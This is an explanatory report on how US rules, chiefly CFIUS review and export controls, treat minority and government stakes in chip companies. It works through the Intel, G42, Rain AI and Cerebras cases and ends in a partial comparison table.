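Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, describes how the US government became one of the company's largest shareholders. The Commerce Department agreed to pay out $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in grant money that it brought forward and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence users. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433 million shares, about 10% of the company.

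The department's promise to vote with the board has three main exceptions. It may vote as it likes when a proposal would breach the agreement, end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government, or seriously impair Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the deal. Intel's press release (2025) described the arrangement as passive ownership.

If every other shareholder were tiny, a 9.9% block would carry 11% of the voting power. On most matters Intel's directors hold that power, because they decide how the government votes. Paisner (2026), an Intel shareholder, objects to this in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, saying the directors could have issued non-voting shares but instead "grabbed the voting power" for themselves. Paisner also argues that no law allowed the government to take the shares.

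Washington's most useful lever in the agreement is probably the warrants Intel issued, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, rather than a vote. They let the department buy another 240 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51% within five years. For every dollar by which the share price exceeds $20 at that point, the other shareholders would lose roughly $240 million. The government can therefore discourage Intel from selling its factories without needing a board seat.

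Court documents from Paisner's lawsuit suggest how Washington got the stake. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's November 2026 report on them. President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China, and the two men met on 11 August 2025. Later that month a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, phoned Intel's chief financial officer. According to Intel's notes, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that the board could refuse and added that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive "in their current form". The directors approved the deal two days later.

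Intel's lawyers dispute that this was extortion. They say the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Trump's account is closer to Paisner's. According to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*, he said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up handing over $10 billion. The Commerce Department had the case moved from Delaware's Chancery Court to federal court in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear it on 10 December 2026.

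On either account, the government had influence over Intel before it held shares. It controlled Intel's grants and much of the regulation the company faces, and Shapiro told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. An ordinary 10% shareholder could not have applied that pressure. A foreign government with a 10% stake would have the votes but almost none of the leverage that made the pressure effective.

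For Intel's customers in Germany, Japan or China, the US government is a foreign state with a large stake in their supplier, and it kept its freedom to vote on anything that would harm Intel's relations with it. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad, where it made 76% of its 2024 revenue. The added danger to those customers is modest, because the US government could already restrict Intel's exports by law. But if a foreign state bought the same shares on the same terms, the investment would not count as passive under the White House's own definition, which excludes voting rights.

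Intel's filing also shows why a state's promise to stay passive may be unreliable. The department may amend the agreement unilaterally to comply with future federal law, and Intel warns that enforcing a contract against a government is inherently uncertain because of the government's legal defences. A chip start-up that accepted a similar promise from a foreign state's fund could face the same difficulty, with less money for legal fees.

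### Microsoft's stake in G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed an agreement, with assurances to the U.S. and UAE governments, on how G42 would handle advanced AI technology securely. Microsoft said it had consulted both governments closely.

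American officials had worried for some time about G42's Chinese connections, which included Huawei equipment and shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and by February 2024 it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft announced its investment and board seat two months later, so the dates don't support crediting them with ending those connections.

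The prospect of a deal could still have influenced G42 before the signature, since it was already working with Microsoft in 2023. Export controls gave it a stronger incentive. In October 2023 the US government extended its licence requirements for advanced AI chips to much of the Middle East. G42 needed those chips from Nvidia, so it had good reason to drop Huawei, whoever its shareholders were.

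Microsoft's investment can fairly be credited with making the change harder to reverse. G42 could have quietly abandoned a policy of its own, but it turned that policy into commitments to a business partner, and a Microsoft executive is now in a position to ask whether the company is keeping them. The minority stake served an American aim here, but most of the pressure came from the US government's control over chip exports.

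### Directors' duties and later intervention

Many company lawyers would say that the law already deals with investors steering a company's decisions. Directors owe their duty of loyalty to the company even if an investor appointed them. A director who delayed a chip to please a foreign ministry would break that duty, and the other shareholders could sue. If they did not, a regulator could still step in once the problem became visible.

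The duty catches crude cases, but it is weaker where pleasing the investor is also good for the company, as it usually is when the investor controls the next round of funding. Directors who accept a condition to keep their company in business are doing their job, and American courts rarely second-guess a business decision by directors who are informed and have no personal conflict. The duty also does not cover national security, so a decision can serve the company's shareholders well and still leave another country's data centres dependent on a hostile state.

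Enforcement is also slow, even with a determined plaintiff. Paisner used his right as a shareholder to obtain internal Intel documents, then sued in March 2026, more than six months after the deal. The hearing comes almost sixteen months after the deal. Intel refused to give him documents on Secure Enclave, citing confidentiality. At a start-up on the NVCA model, where investors waive the right to obtain internal documents, an outvoted shareholder may lack the evidence to sue. Even a clear decision may not settle matters. At Arm's Chinese joint venture, the chief executive stayed in place for nearly two years after the board voted to remove him.

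Later action by regulators works better against steering than against leaks. If a government orders an investor to sell its shares, the investor loses its votes, vetoes and board seat, but it still knows any design it has already seen. Steering also takes time and involves many people, some of whom are likely to object. But a regulator has to find out first, and a manager who acts on an investor's wishes without being told leaves no instruction to discover. By then the start-up may have spent two years building its chip around the customer the investor preferred, and a forced sale would not recover that time.

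## How do US rules treat non-controlling stakes in chip firms?

Until 2018, CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US, could act on a foreign stake only if it gave the investor control of the company. Congress gave the President power to block foreign takeovers on national security grounds in 1988 and revised the review process in 2007. Both laws used control as the test, according to Legalink's legal guide *The Expanding Scope*. For example, if a foreign fund bought 8% of a chip start-up, sent an observer to its board and read its architecture documents, CFIUS usually had no power to review the deal.

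Congress tried to close this gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). According to the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, the law kept the committee's power over deals that bring control and added power over some that don't. Treasury tested part of the new power in a pilot programme for critical technology from November 2018, and the full rules took effect on 13 February 2020. Treasury rejected some commenters' request to exempt deals below a certain value, explaining in the Federal Register that the committee judges each deal on its own facts, including its size.

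The committee's authority to review a small stake depends on whether the investor is foreign, whether the deal could give the investor control, what the company makes, and what they get besides shares.

### Who counts as foreign

Foreign citizens, governments and companies all count as foreign persons, and so does any entity they control. A fund registered in Delaware is a foreign person if a foreign company controls it. A company registered abroad is not a foreign person if US nationals own most of it and no foreigner controls it. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, has the full definitions.

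FIRRMA also required Treasury to limit the new power to certain categories of foreign investor, which Treasury did by exempting "excepted investors" from a few friendly states. The first were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, chosen because they share intelligence with the United States and their defence industries are closely tied to America's. To qualify, a company from one of these states must draw at least three quarters of its directors and board observers from nationals of excepted states or the United States, and anyone holding 10% or more of it must also come from one of them. Investors from excepted states must also own most of the company if it is listed in one of those countries, and at least 80% if it isn't. The exemption covers only non-controlling investments, so the committee can still review a takeover by a British company.

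Commenters also asked for a "trusted investor" category based on an investor's own record. Treasury declined to add one to the jurisdictional test, but in 2025 it began a pilot programme to speed up reviews for investors it already knows.

### Control with 7% of the votes

US law defines control as the power to decide a company's important matters, whether or not the investor uses that power. According to eCFR's *Control*, these matters include moving or closing research facilities, ending significant contracts, appointing senior managers and setting policy on non-public technical information. The regulation's examples set no minimum shareholding. An investor with 7% of the votes controls the company if it can end significant contracts, and one with 9% controls it if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives.

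An investor does not gain control merely by having the right to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets, stop the company from guaranteeing its majority owners' debts, or buy enough new shares to keep its percentage stake. In another example, an investor with 13%, one of seven board seats and only these protections does not control the company.

The NVCA's optional list of decisions that need approval from investors' directors, such as dismissing senior executives, goes well beyond these protections. If a foreign fund alone chose the director whose approval the company needed, the committee could plausibly treat the fund as controlling the company with an 8% stake. The committee also considers investors who act together, so five unrelated foreigners with 10% each control a company if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a block and one American holds the other half.

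A control deal is reviewable whatever the company makes. For all other stakes, the company's business matters.

### Which chip firms are covered

The committee can review a non-controlling stake only in a TID US business, a US company involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Chip firms usually qualify through technology, because designing, making, testing or developing even one critical technology is enough. The regulations define critical technology almost entirely by reference to export-control lists.

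For chips, the main list that determines which technologies count as critical is the Commerce Control List, the Commerce Department's list of items subject to export controls. An item on it is critical if Commerce controls it under a multilateral agreement, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. "Emerging and foundational" technologies that Commerce controls under a 2018 export law are also critical. A product that Commerce lists only for other reasons, or doesn't list at all, is not critical on these grounds. Commerce controls the most advanced AI accelerators for regional stability, so their American designers are covered even if they own no factory.

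Chip IP firms are a harder case. The start-up imagined earlier licenses a memory controller to three makers of AI accelerators. Its customers' chips may be on the list, but the controller may not be, and the export rules may not treat its design as technology for making a listed chip. If neither the controller nor its design is covered, a foreign investor could take a stake with an observer seat, and the committee would have no power to review it.

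The firm must also be a US business. A foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States does not qualify, even if it licenses technology to American customers and supports them remotely. The committee therefore cannot review a stake in a purely foreign IP firm, no matter how many American chips contain its designs.

### Access, seats and involvement

A non-controlling investment in a TID business becomes a "covered investment", which the committee may review, if it gives the investor any of the rights listed in FindLaw's *Covered investment*. These include access to material nonpublic technical information; a board seat, an observer's place or the right to nominate a director; and involvement, beyond voting its shares, in substantive decisions about the company's critical technology.

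For a chip firm, technical information counts only if it is necessary to design, make, develop or test a critical technology. Financial results don't count. FindLaw gives the example of a fund with a 5% stake whose contract entitles it to hear when the company finishes a prototype. That news alone doesn't count because it has no technical detail. A right of access counts even if the investor never uses it. Treasury wrote that jurisdiction arises once the investor has the right, regardless of when the investor exercises it.

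It is unclear whether the word "necessary" covers the reasons a design failed, since a competent team could design the chip without knowing them. Knowledge of an unpatched flaw fits the definition even less well. The definition explicitly includes information about vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, but its part on critical technology does not mention them. It is therefore better suited to concerns about a state copying a chip than to concerns about a state attacking one.

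The rule on board seats makes up for much of this, because the committee does not have to show that the investor learned anything. An observer seat is enough, even if the company sends the observer out of the room whenever engineers speak. The rule also applies if the seat is on the board of a parent company whose subsidiary designs the chip.

An investor can be involved in a substantive decision without holding a veto. Involvement includes giving input into the decision, advising the person who makes it, or helping to choose the officers who will. Substantive decisions include pricing, supply arrangements, research budgets, manufacturing locations and partnerships. This part of the law best covers steering, and it could apply to an investor that only advises a start-up's chief technology officer on which memory to support. But the investment has to provide that role, and a committee may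 find nothing in the contracts to show that a manager listens to the investor because he needs its money next year.

The table applies the rules to stakes in an American company that designs a listed AI chip. The percentages come from worked examples in the eCFR and CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are not covered investments*.

| Foreign investor's stake and rights | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 7%, bought on the stock exchange, no other rights | Not reviewable |
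| 4% and a board observer | Covered investment |
| 4% and a board observer, held by an excepted investor | Not reviewable |
| 13% and one of seven directors, with standard protections | Covered investment |
| 9% and a veto over dismissing senior executives | Control |

The committee can also review a change in an investor's rights after the purchase, even if no shares change hands. For example, it can review the change if a company gives a director to an investor with a passive 10% stake. An investor already cleared to hold 4% and an observer seat can usually buy another 5% without a new review, as long as it gains no further rights.

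### The 10% rule for passive investment

The 10% rule in US law protects investors less than its reputation suggests. The committee does not treat a holding of 10% or less as a control deal if the investor holds it "solely for the purpose of passive investment". FindLaw's *Solely for the purpose of passive investment* sets out the conditions. The investor must not hold any right that would give it control, or plan to exercise control. It must have no technical access, board or observer rights, involvement in substantive decisions, or purpose other than passive investment. It must also do nothing inconsistent with being passive.

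An earlier version of *Solely for the purpose of passive investment*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, required only that an investor have passive intentions and act consistently with them. It did not cover technical information, so an investor that read design documents but stayed out of management could have argued that it was passive. Under the current wording, a 2% stake with an observer seat is not passive.

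### Funds and convertible interests

According to the eCFR, a foreign limited partner's seat on an American fund's advisory board is exempt from review only if it brings no technical access and meets several other conditions. A general partner who is not foreign must manage the fund alone. The advisory board must not be able to approve or block the fund's investments or its decisions about the companies it owns. The limited partner must not control the fund or be able to unilaterally dismiss the general partner or set the general partner's pay. It must also have none of the access or rights that would make a direct stake reviewable.

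The conditions do not depend on how much money the limited partner supplied. In one of the regulation's examples, two limited partners each hold 49% of a partnership, and only the general partner, who holds the other 2%, controls it. If each limited partner could veto major investments and choose who represents the partnership on company boards, all three partners would have control.

The regulations call convertible loans, warrants and similar instruments "contingent equity interests" and treat buying one as an investment, so the committee can review the purchase if it comes with an observer seat or technical access. The committee decides case by case whether to count rights at the time of purchase if the holder will gain them only on conversion, and it may also review the later conversion. When officials trace who owns the investor, warrants count immediately, so a company holding warrants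 that would give it half the votes in another company already counts as its parent.

### When an investor must file

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* lists the exceptions, for which the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

One rule makes filing mandatory if a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state, other than an excepted one, holds at least 49% of the votes in that investor. eCFR's *Substantial interest* shows how to trace ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose a government owns 75% of company B, B owns 51% of company A, and A buys 30% of a chip designer. Because B has a majority of A, officials treat B as owning all of it, so the government's interest in A is 75% and the parties must file. If B owned 49% of A, the government's interest would be 36.75%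 (49% of 75%), and this rule would not require filing.

Few small holdings meet the test. A fund wholly owned by a foreign government could buy 24% of an American accelerator designer and take a board seat, and the rule would not require a filing. If a general partner runs the fund, only the government's interest in the general partner counts, so the government could supply nearly all of the fund's money and stay below the 49% threshold.

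The rule on critical technology is much broader and has no minimum stake. The parties must file if the investor is gaining control or making a covered investment, and the company would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor or to anyone who holds at least 25% of the votes in the investor. Officials add together the holdings of bodies that belong to the same state. They also ignore most licence exceptions, so a company may have to file even if it could lawfully send the technology to the investor. An American-managed fund can be exempt from both filing rules if its foreign limited partners have no say over its investments.

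With only a financial information clause, the state fund's 8% stake in the start-up is not a covered investment, provided the fund's right to visit and question managers excludes technical matters. The stake is covered if the fund has a board observer. The parties must then file if exporting the start-up's chip technology to the fund's country requires a licence, even though 8% is below the 25% threshold in the rule on foreign governments.

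Changes in export policy therefore change who must file. Commerce added licence requirements for advanced AI chips and related technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singaporean fund that takes an observer seat at an American accelerator designer will now probably have to file. This could affect many investors, since Singaporean investors filed 13 short-form declarations in 2025, the third-highest number of any country.

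### Access as a customer

Suppose a foreign company buys chips from an American start-up and also owns 5% of it, with no board rights. Under the supply contract, the buyer's engineers receive non-public interface specifications and test results. It is unclear whether this access makes the stake a covered investment.

The definition applies to an investment that "affords" the investor access. In the regulation's example of source-code access, the investor gets the code "pursuant to the terms of the investment". On this reading, the customer's stake is not covered, because the customer gets the specifications through the supply contract and would have received them without owning a share.

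Other passages support a wider reading. Treasury's explanation of the rule refers to a foreign investor that "has been afforded access", without requiring that the access come from the share purchase. The committee may also review a change in an investor's rights "with respect to" the company if the change could result in a covered investment. The phrase "with respect to" is not limited to rights in a shareholder agreement. If a passive investor signed a joint development contract a year after buying its shares, the committee could reasonably argue that the investor's rights had changed.

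The definition of substantive decisions includes decisions about who gets access to critical technology under customer agreements. It therefore covers an investor with a say in which customers see the design, but not a customer that merely receives it. The drafters did not mention customers in the rule on access.

The narrower reading is probably right when the customer had its access before buying shares and the investment added nothing to it. It is much weaker if the parties negotiated the stake and the supply contract together, or if one depended on the other. The committee may also review any arrangement structured to evade the law, such as one bargain split into two contracts. None of the examples attached to these definitions involves an investor that is also a customer, so a cautious company would file.

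CFIUS cannot review an ordinary supply contract, so export controls normally govern dealings with a customer that owns no shares. Export controls also limit what the start-up can give a customer that does own shares. The practical gap is therefore technical information that the start-up can lawfully send to the customer's country without a licence.

### Conditions, forced sales and penalties

The parties can file a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which leads to a review of up to 45 days and sometimes an investigation of 45 more. If the committee finds a risk that other laws don't deal with, it can negotiate or impose a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions for the deal to go ahead.

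Several of the conditions CFIUS reports using in 2025 suit a minority stake in a chip company. The committee can restrict the sharing of technical information, limit communication between investor and company, require approval before foreign visits, and require notice and approval before the investor increases its stake or rights. To guard against supply interruptions, it can require the company to keep supplying the US government for a set period. Agencies check compliance through audits, inspections and company reports. They were monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025.

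If conditions won't work, the President can prohibit the deal or order the investor to sell, though parties often withdraw before that. A sale order may need enforcing. For example, the Justice Department went to court after the President ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

Companies can also face penalties for breaking an agreement, making false statements or failing to make a compulsory filing. Under enforcement rules revised in November 2024, Treasury can give the parties as little as three business days to respond to proposed conditions, and it can demand information about past deals that the parties never filed. The committee imposed five civil penalties in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. In 2025 the committee formally found two failures to make a compulsory filing.

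A deal that CFIUS has cleared is normally safe from a second review, unless someone misled the committee or broke the conditions. But its power to call in deals that nobody filed never expires, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 the committee identified thousands of possible cases from tips, press reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

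### Filings in 2025

The committee reviewed or assessed 347 deals in 2025, up from 325 the year before. Of these, 140 were declarations and 207 were notices. Filing was mandatory for 51 of the declarations.

| Outcome in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations cleared in the 30-day assessment | 92 of 140 |
| Notices that went to a full investigation | 114 of 207 |
| Notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 25 of 207 |
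| Notices withdrawn | 61 of 207 |
| Withdrawn notices whose parties abandoned the deal | 10 |
| Presidential orders to prohibit or unwind a deal | 2 |

Only 15 of the 25 notices with conditions ended in a mitigation agreement and clearance. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's reading, attributes the lower level of mitigation partly to gaps in government funding and describes it as consistent with the administration's aim of speeding up investment. Site visits to check compliance fell from 79 in 2024 to 40.

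Companies that make semiconductors and other electronic components accounted for 16 notices in 2023, four in 2024 and 17 in 2025, plus four declarations each year. These counts are a rough guide to the chip industry because they include deals that the parties withdrew and refiled, and some chip design firms probably appear under research or computer services instead.

Investors from China filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but accounted for only eight of the 166 filings that involved American critical technology companies. Japanese investors accounted for 20. Chinese investors may be avoiding these companies because they expect a refusal, or some may be buying stakes without filing. The published totals don't show how far either explanation applies, and they combine takeovers with minority stakes.

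## What happened when US reviewers examined minority stakes in chip firms?

CFIUS publishes yearly totals but does not comment on individual deals, so the public learns about particular stakes from other sources. People close to a deal may talk to reporters, which is how a Saudi fund's forced exit from the start-up Rain AI became public. A company that wants to list its shares may also have to disclose its dealings with the committee to prospective investors, as Cerebras did. Both companies are in Silicon Valley and design AI chips, and the investors in both cases came from the Gulf.

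### A Saudi fund sells its shares in Rain AI

Rain AI, also known as Rain Neuromorphics, is a startup backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman that designs chips that mimic the way the brain works. It raised $25 million in 2022, with Prosperity7, a venture fund backed by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, as a lead investor. Sometime in the year before November 2023, CFIUS told the fund to unwind the deal, and the fund sold its shares. Varghese reported this for Reuters in *US compels Saudi fund to exit Altman-backed AI chip startup*, citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources.

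Varghese's account gave neither the size of the stake nor the committee's reasons, and the Treasury would say only that CFIUS does not comment on deals it may or may not be reviewing. Lead investors often ask for a board seat. If Prosperity7 had one, and Rain's chips counted as critical technology, the committee could have reviewed a stake of any size. The review may also have been related to export policy, since in August 2023 the US government extended its restrictions on advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to some countries in the Middle East. Officials who were limiting the region's access to finished accelerators had reason to scrutinize a Saudi state-linked fund that was helping to finance the design of new ones.

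The sale ended any votes and access Prosperity7 had, but it could not take back any information the fund had already gained during due diligence and perhaps a year or more as a shareholder.

### Cerebras and its largest customer

Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, while other designers cut each wafer into many separate dies. The company describes its processor as 58 times larger than the leading graphics chip. Data moves much faster within a chip than between chips, so Cerebras machines answer AI users' requests quickly. The company delivered its first systems in 2020 and had little revenue before 2023.

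G42, the Abu Dhabi company in which Microsoft later invested, bought 1% of Cerebras through an affiliate in 2021. It paid $40 million, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). G42 then became the main buyer of Cerebras's machines, and in 2024 it accounted for 85% of Cerebras's $290 million in revenue.

In May 2024 G42 agreed to make a much larger investment in Cerebras, paying $335 million for 22.9 million new preferred shares, at $14.66 each, if regulators approved. Share counts in Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, imply that these shares would have given G42 about 14% of the company at the end of 2024, on top of its 2021 holding and leaving aside employees' share options. The largest holder named in the prospectus, the fund manager Fidelity, has 20.4 million shares, so G42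 would probably have been Cerebras' largest shareholder as well as its largest customer.

The agreement also let G42 buy more shares at 17.5% below market value if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services. A separate commercial agreement, signed the same month, included price and volume commitments.

### Eight months with CFIUS

Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice with CFIUS in July 2024. In September they changed the terms so that G42 would receive a different series of preferred shares, with no votes but otherwise the same rights. That month Cerebras also announced its plans to go public.

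The companies then wanted to withdraw the notice because they did not believe that CFIUS had jurisdiction over sales of non-voting securities, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. That is doubtful as a general rule, because an investor without a vote can still have technical access, a place in the boardroom or a part in substantive decisions. The companies would have been right if G42's shares brought none of these.

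The committee kept the case open for about six months after the switch to non-voting shares. The whole process took more than eight months, while a review and a full investigation normally take 90 days. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain part of the delay, but the committee evidently did not think the switch settled the case.

In the first quarter of 2025, the companies made further concessions. They agreed in principle that G42 would leave the existing share agreement and, if it still wanted to invest, sign a new one for non-voting shares. They also agreed to remove the price and volume commitments from the commercial agreement. Cerebras reports that, based on these representations, CFIUS granted the company's request to withdraw the notice on 27 March 2025. CFIUS has not published its reasons, but the change to the commercial agreement suggests that reviewers were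 considering G42's role as a customer as well as its shares.

Four days later Cerebras announced that it had clearance, and its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, thanked President Trump on LinkedIn. Cerebras and G42 actually had permission to withdraw their filing. That does not protect a deal as formal clearance does, so the committee could still have examined the purchase if the companies had gone ahead on terms it disliked.

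### The purchase lapses and G42 returns

G42's planned purchases of Cerebras shares did not go ahead. Either side could end the share agreement if the purchase had not closed by 15 April 2025, and that date passed without a new contract. Later that year Cerebras removed G42 from the agreement, which cancelled G42's option to buy more shares. The May 2024 commercial agreement also ended.

Because G42's right to buy lapsed, the arrangement that satisfied CFIUS was never tested. Cerebras gives no reason for the lapse in its accounts, and it is hard to explain on price alone. At the end of 2024 the company valued its preferred shares at $30.56 each, more than twice what G42 would have paid. In its accounts, it valued G42's right to buy at $363 million. By May 2026, when Cerebras was offering shares to the public at $150 to $160, the shares G42 could have bought would have been worth about $3.5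 billion. Nineteen days may have been too short to write a new contract, or G42 may have lost interest in shares with no votes and no supply commitments attached.

In December 2025 Semafor reported that G42 no longer appeared on Cerebras's list of investors. Neither company responded to Semafor's request for comment, and it is unclear what happened to the 2021 shares. That same month Cerebras issued G42 a warrant for 1.86 million non-voting shares at one cent each, which G42 exercised in January 2026. G42 paid about $18,600 for shares that Cerebras valued at $152 million. At the end of March, they made up almost exactly 1% of the company.

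Cerebras accounts for the warrant as a customer discount and will deduct its value from the related revenue, which could arrive as late as October 2031. The warrant therefore restored, in a smaller form, a link between G42's orders and its ownership that the two companies had agreed to end in 2025. But the new shares vested at once, and the holding does not grow as G42 orders more. In April 2026 Cerebras issued a near-identical warrant for 1.66 million shares, listing the buyer only as an accredited investor.

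The new shares are what Cerebras calls Class N shares. The company had authorised none of them at the end of 2024 and 37.1 million a year later. They earn the same dividends as ordinary shares but have no vote on general matters. A Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it, except in transfers within a corporate group or when the holder gives notice that they want to keep it non-voting. G42 therefore cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, though an outside buyer could gain votes by buying them. Those votes would have little effect, because founders, employees and early investors hold Class B shares with 20 votes each, which were to carry about 99% of the voting power after the listing.

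Class N shareholders must approve any change to the class's terms. G42 held more than 90% of the class at the end of March, so it could probably have blocked such a change alone. That power protects the value of its shares but gives G42 no say over chips or customers.

### What the Senate Democrats object to

The Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee see the case very differently from Feldman. Their report, *American National Security for Sale*, lists CFIUS's approval of G42's investment first among ten government actions that benefited the United Arab Emirates. The staff say CFIUS approved it despite G42's connections to China. They cite press reports that G42 had supplied American technology that helped China improve its missiles, and that it moved its Chinese holdings to another firm instead of cutting its ties.

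The staff also write that four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. They believe the sequence of events raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

For Cerebras, the evidence for that charge is mainly timing, and some of it counts against the charge. G42 gave up its voting rights in September 2024, before the presidential election. The committee continued its review for two months after the inauguration and ended it only after the companies had promised to drop their commercial commitments. The staff also call the result an approval, although the parties withdrew their notice and the investment never closed. But the new administration did make the final decision, and the suspicion is hard to dispel because nobody outside has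 seen the committee's reasoning.

The staff's concern about China is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on the cryptocurrency deal. Republicans had also raised it. Mike Gallagher, then a congressman, said in 2024 that he was glad to see G42 reduce its investments in Chinese companies. If the fear was that technology might pass through Abu Dhabi to Beijing, taking away G42's votes did little to prevent that.

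### Did the remedy reduce the risk?

Removing G42's votes was worthwhile because they would have given it real influence over choosing directors and approving a sale of Cerebras. Feldman owned about 5% of the company in 2026 and its other leading founder about 3%, so no founder alone could have outvoted a 14% holder. The other large shareholders were investment firms, which might well have disagreed on a contested question.

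Switching to non-voting shares did little to limit G42's access to the technology. The shares it agreed to take in September 2024 kept every other right of the original ones, and most of what G42 could learn about the hardware came from being a customer. It had Cerebras machines in its own data centres, where Cerebras offers to manage them, and Cerebras also builds custom AI models for its customers. Engineers who work with the machines every day are more likely to find a weakness in them than shareholders who read the annual report.

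Export licences address this risk more directly. Cerebras needs a US government licence to send its systems to the Emirates, and it has licences covering G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), its other big customer there. The licences require both seller and buyer to follow strict security rules against diversion and misuse, and the government can revoke them if either fails to comply. These conditions apply whether or not the customer owns shares in Cerebras.

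The commercial relationship matters most for steering, because a customer that supplies 85% of a start-up's revenue can influence it without a vote. Cerebras had also relied on advance payments from G42 and MBZUAI to fund its operations. It warns investors that in some circumstances it may have to refund unspent advances on demand, and that it might not have the cash. This possibility gives a customer some of the leverage of a lender.

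Removing the price and volume commitments could have either weakened or strengthened G42's influence over Cerebras. It would have freed Cerebras to sell scarce machines to others if Cerebras had promised to deliver set quantities at set prices, but left Cerebras more dependent on G42's goodwill if G42 had promised to buy. The published accounts do not make clear which company the commitments bound, and they may have bound both.

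The revenue figures for 2025 show how little the review changed the dependence on Abu Dhabi:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras's total revenue | $290 million | $510 million |
| G42's share | 85% | 24% |
| MBZUAI's share | Not given | 62% |

G42 and MBZUAI, which accounting rules treat as related parties, together supplied 86% of revenue in 2025, or about $439 million. G42 alone supplied about $247 million the year before. The sharp fall in G42's own share therefore doesn't show that revenue diversified.

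Cerebras's dependence began to ease only when other money arrived. It raised $1.1 billion from investors in autumn 2025 and another $1 billion early in 2026, and in December 2025 OpenAI signed a multi-year contract worth more than $20 billion for computing capacity. CFIUS did not arrange any of these deals. The delayed listing also benefited existing shareholders, since G42 had agreed in 2024 to a price less than a tenth of what Cerebras sought from the public two years later. In early May 2026 the company was seeking $115 to $125 a share, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026), and it raised the range a week later. A start-up with less demand for its product might have run out of cash while it waited.

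OpenAI's terms with Cerebras also show how much a customer can obtain without votes. OpenAI received a warrant for up to 33.4 million non-voting Class N shares, about 15% of the company if it earned them all. It lent Cerebras $1 billion, and the two companies agreed to design future models and hardware together. The contract also restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. OpenAI is American, so its position raises no question for CFIUS, but a foreign state's company with the same terms would have a say over who could buy an American accelerator while owning only non-voting shares.

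The Cerebras remedy therefore had a limited effect. It removed a large block of votes that G42 could have used, and the promise to end the commercial commitments came closer to addressing the actual source of G42's influence. On technical access, the remedy changed little beyond the legal form of the relationship.

### Stakes outside the dispute

Another Cerebras shareholder with a connection to Abu Dhabi has attracted much less attention. Alpha Wave, a New York-based investment firm, held 6.4% of the company in March 2026 through three funds. The largest held about 4.3%, and its general partner is a joint venture between Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Senate Banking Democrats cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate took over G42's China fund.

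That Alpha Wave fund bought $45 million of Cerebras shares in September 2024, the month G42's shares lost their voting rights. It bought them in the same financing round as G42's planned purchase. Alpha Wave's shares kept their voting rights and carry 20 votes each under the structure adopted for the listing. Until the listing, Alpha Wave was also party to the investor agreement that governed the election of directors.

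None of this shows that Lunate has learned anything or influenced anyone. The prospectus does not link any of the directors to Alpha Wave, and an American manages the firm's investments. Whether the fund counts as foreign under US rules depends largely on the joint venture's internal terms. It probably does if Lunate can veto the general partner's important decisions, but otherwise it may not.

| Stake | Size and price | Votes | Worry voiced in public | Outcome |
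|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity7 in Rain AI, 2022 | Size not reported; a lead investor in a $25 million round | Not reported | None given | Sold after CFIUS review, by November 2023 |
| G42 in Cerebras, 2021 | 1% for $40 million | Not reported | G42's ties to China | Off the investor list by December 2025 |
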